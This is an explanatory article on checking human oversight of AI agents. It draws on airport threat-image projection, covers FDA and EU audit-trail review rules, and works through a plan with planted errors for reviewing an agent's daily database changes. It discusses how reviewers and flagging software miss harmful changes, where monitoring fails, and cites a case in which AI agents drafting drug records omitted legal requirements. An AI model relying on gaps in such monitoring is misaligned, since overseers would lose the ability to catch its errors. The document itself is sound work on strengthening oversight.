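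One reason may be that many planted images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a representative sample of these images and judged that 34% had visible artefacts, an unrealistic scenario or both.

Planted images can also become less useful over time. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images annually. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognize the images, and the data don't show which. Once most people scored around 90%, their scores hardly distinguished them. By the last half-year, a screener had to see 324 images for the score to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% of screeners hadn't seen that many.

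Planting is better established as a way to measure people's watchfulness than as a way to increase it. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites earlier work as showing that it does increase watchfulness, and more frequent targets should in theory offset people's tendency to miss rare ones. Buser and colleagues couldn't test for this effect because they had no comparison group without planted images.

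But the scores are useful for comparing working conditions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study of planted-image data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

Planting requires upkeep of the image library and a second look at each bag, but a more worrying drawback is that screeners who only ever meet fictional threats may assume a bag is safe when the system reports that it added nothing. A reviewer of agents' changes could likewise query a strange merge, learn that it isn't a test, and conclude that it must be fine. Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests partly for this reason.

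### Planting errors in change records

A planted error in a customer database could do real damage if somebody acted on it, so the company should plant errors only in copies:

1. Copy a recent change, with the records as they stood before and after, and alter the copy so that it contains an error. For example, a correct merge of one woman's two records becomes a merge of a mother and daughter if one date of birth changes.
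2. Put the copy in the reviewers' queue and keep it out of the live database and the audit trail. The "approve" and "reverse" buttons must affect only the copy.
3. Give it a label that the reviewers can't see but other programs can, so that no program emails the customer, passes the error to the agent as a lesson, or counts it in the month's statistics.
4. Tell the reviewer as soon as they respond, before they telephone anyone about it.
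5. Remove every copy on a fixed date, and have a second person check the removals against a list.

If the copied change was waiting for review, the original has to go back into the queue. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, as the airport screeners did, but not which items are planted.

Suppose the company plants 20 errors in a month and reviewers find 14, or 70%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%, so reviewers may be missing anywhere from one in seven such errors to about half. If they found 17 the month before, the drop could easily be chance. After three months at the same rate, with 42 found out of 60, the interval narrows to 57% to 80%.

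These numbers describe the team as a whole. If five people share the 20 errors, each sees four a month and would need more than two years to reach the 100 that Buser and colleagues needed for even a rough comparison. Missing three of four errors is mostly bad luck, so it is a poor reason to discipline a reviewer.

The six misses are worth examining one by one. For example, if nobody opened four of them and reviewers opened and approved the other two, then reviewers recognised 14 of the 16 errors they looked at. In that case, the company should give them more time before it redesigns the screen. The company should also run the 20 errors through its flagging software separately, because a reviewer can't find an error that never reaches the queue.

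The 70% applies only to errors like the planted ones. If all 20 are deletions of whole tables, the result doesn't show how often reviewers catch bad merges. The planted errors should be of the same kinds as real ones and as hard to spot, and the best source is the company's own past mistakes. But somebody noticed those mistakes, so a few people who know the work should add some that could have gone unnoticed. Made-up customers are a poor choice, because a salesperson who knows the accounts would spot them at once.

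The company also has to count how many sound changes reviewers reject, because someone who rejects everything would find all 20 planted errors. The airport study couldn't count such false alarms, since its system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which contained forbidden liquids or unpacked electronics.

Some errors can't be planted in a single item. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026), a consultant describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Staff approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site's problems never rated above medium. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and some of its problems should have been rated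 high. No reviewer could have seen that in one rating, so somebody has to look at the totals as well.

### How inspectors check review in drug factories

Drug manufacturers have to review audit trails, and government inspectors check whether they do. The trail on a laboratory instrument can show that an analyst repeated a test, deleted a result or changed a setting, actions that might not appear in the final report.

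The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares reviewing an audit trail to looking at crossed-out entries on paper. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), FDA's guidance on good manufacturing practice, says that whoever reviews a record should also review its audit trail. Reviewers should check the trail on the same timetable as the data, which for many records means before the company releases the batch. Where the regulations set no timetable, the company chooses one based on risk. Reviewers can't share a login, because each review has to be traceable to one person. FDA also asks companies to ensure that "the reliability of the review is proven", but doesn't explain how. One way would be to plant errors and check whether reviewers find them.

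Under the July 2025 draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, which the EU and an international group of medicines inspectorates prepared together, a written procedure should set out who reviews what and when. The reviewer should not have been involved in the work and should check the reason for each change. The review should come before the batch is released unless the company can justify the risk of finding a problem later. Companies should also check periodically that the reviews took place and what came of them. According to GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP Guide*, regulators planned to finish revising the annex in the last quarter of 2026.

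Neither regulator wants people to read every line with equal care. The draft says that "reviewing all entries in an audit trail record may not be effective", and it encourages companies to use software. This would allow review by exception, in which people read only the entries that software picks out. In *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), the UK regulator, MHRA, likewise said it doesn't expect routine forensic checks. But the draft also requires companies to validate their computer systems before use, so a company that reviews by exception should be able to show that its software picks out the right entries.

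FDA's *Warning Letter 320-25-46* (2025), to Aspen Pharmacare, describes a South African factory that filled sterile eye products. Neither the production team nor the quality team reviewed the electronic data and audit trails before releasing batches. On 25 July 2024, operators tested one batch's sterilising filter nine times. Five tests failed, the operators aborted three, and the last one passed. They reported only the pass. Anyone who had opened the audit trail would have found nine tests where the paperwork showed one, and a simple rule for repeated tests would have flagged the repeats.

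Review by exception is much weaker when entries are missing. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026) describes a case at Ava, an Illinois manufacturer with no written procedure for reviewing audit trails. The audit trail for one instrument showed no activity for a week in September 2025, but the company's usage log showed that staff had tested drugs on it that week. A rule that searches entries does not flag an empty log. To notice the gap, software or a person has to compare the log with a second record, such as a list of the jobs an agent was given.

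Regulators have begun to apply the same thinking to AI. In April 2026, FDA cited another manufacturer, which had used AI agents to write specifications, procedures and production records. The company's staff told investigators they hadn't known about certain legal requirements because the agent hadn't mentioned them, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). FDA responded that an authorised person in the quality unit must review and approve what an agent produces.

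Europe's draft Annex 22, on AI, goes further. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person checks its output, Pharmaceutical Online explains, the company should monitor that person's performance "like any other manual process", so a signature wouldn't be enough.

### A plan for 12,000 changes a day

The company with 12,000 changes a day can now put the pieces together. The plan keeps these figures from earlier:

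- Six changes a day are harmful, and two of those are among the 200 merges.
- Sorting puts 240 changes in the class to read beforehand, 2,160 in the class where harm would stay hidden, and 9,600 in the class with no routine reader.
- The flagging software catches 90% of harmful changes and flags 2% of harmless ones.
- Reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful changes they read, as in the planted test.

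It also assumes that the 200 merges are among the 240 changes that need reading beforehand, and that the other four harmful changes are spread evenly over the remaining 11,800. It assumes that a held or flagged change takes two minutes to read properly and a sampled one takes 30 seconds.

The company saves both customers' records before every merge, so it can let a merge go ahead unless the software flags it. That leaves about six merges a day to hold, plus the 40 other changes that nobody can undo.

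| Treatment | Changes a day | Reader | Time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held for approval | 46: six flagged merges and 40 others | Someone who knows the account or system | 92 minutes |
| Flagged, read before the deadline | 44 of the 2,160 | Owner of the changed item | 88 minutes |
| Sampled | 100: 40 unflagged merges, 40 unflagged changes from the 2,160, 20 from the 9,600 | A reviewer outside the team that runs the agent | 50 minutes |
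| Left unread | 11,810 | Nobody | None |

The reading takes 3 hours 50 minutes a day. Preparing 20 planted errors a month, at an assumed 15 minutes each, adds 15 minutes a day. Correcting each harmful change that reviewers find adds perhaps half an hour, which is also an assumption. The total is about five hours a day, compared with 20 hours of reading after sorting alone and 100 hours for reading everything.

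With those five hours, the company catches about 1.8 of its six harmful changes a day. The software or the reviewers miss about one more, and just over three are in the class that nobody routinely reads. Reading everything would catch 4.2. The plan is therefore sensible only if the harmful changes in the unread class are mistakes that do little harm and that somebody will notice anyway, like the spoilt draft. If real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, as they were at the airport, the 1.8 is also too high.

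Each month, the company plants its 20 errors among the roughly 1,800 held and flagged changes that people read. That is about one in 90, less often than at the airport. It then checks the results against limits set in advance:

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or fewer of 20 planted errors found | Reviewers have got worse, or have too little time | Find the stage where each miss happened, and fix that stage |
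| More than 54 of 60 found over three months | The planted errors have become easy or familiar | Replace the ones that everybody finds |
| Fewer than 12 merge flags rejected in a month, when about 25 are expected | The agent has improved, or reviewers are waving merges through | Look at the planted merges to see which it is |
| Three bad merges found among the month's 800 sampled | The software misses more than 10% of bad merges | Hold every merge until somebody has fixed the test |
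| Two harmful changes found among the month's 400 readings from the unread class | The class contains a fault nobody expected | Search for similar changes, and start flagging that kind |

The first limit is low because a score based on only 20 errors varies a lot by chance. A team that finds 70% of errors on average would score nine or fewer in under 2% of months, so a score that low is unlikely to be a false alarm. A team that had slipped to 40% would score that low in about three months out of four. A team that had slipped to 50% would do so in only about two months out of five, so the company should watch the three-month total too.

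The last limit works similarly. At the assumed rate, the 400 readings have about a 13% chance of including one harmful change and less than a 1% chance of including two. Finding one is a reason to correct that change and look for others like it, while finding two is a reason to doubt the sorting.

Holding every merge takes the most time of any response in the table. It would add about six and a half hours of reading a day, so the company needs to know in advance who would do it.
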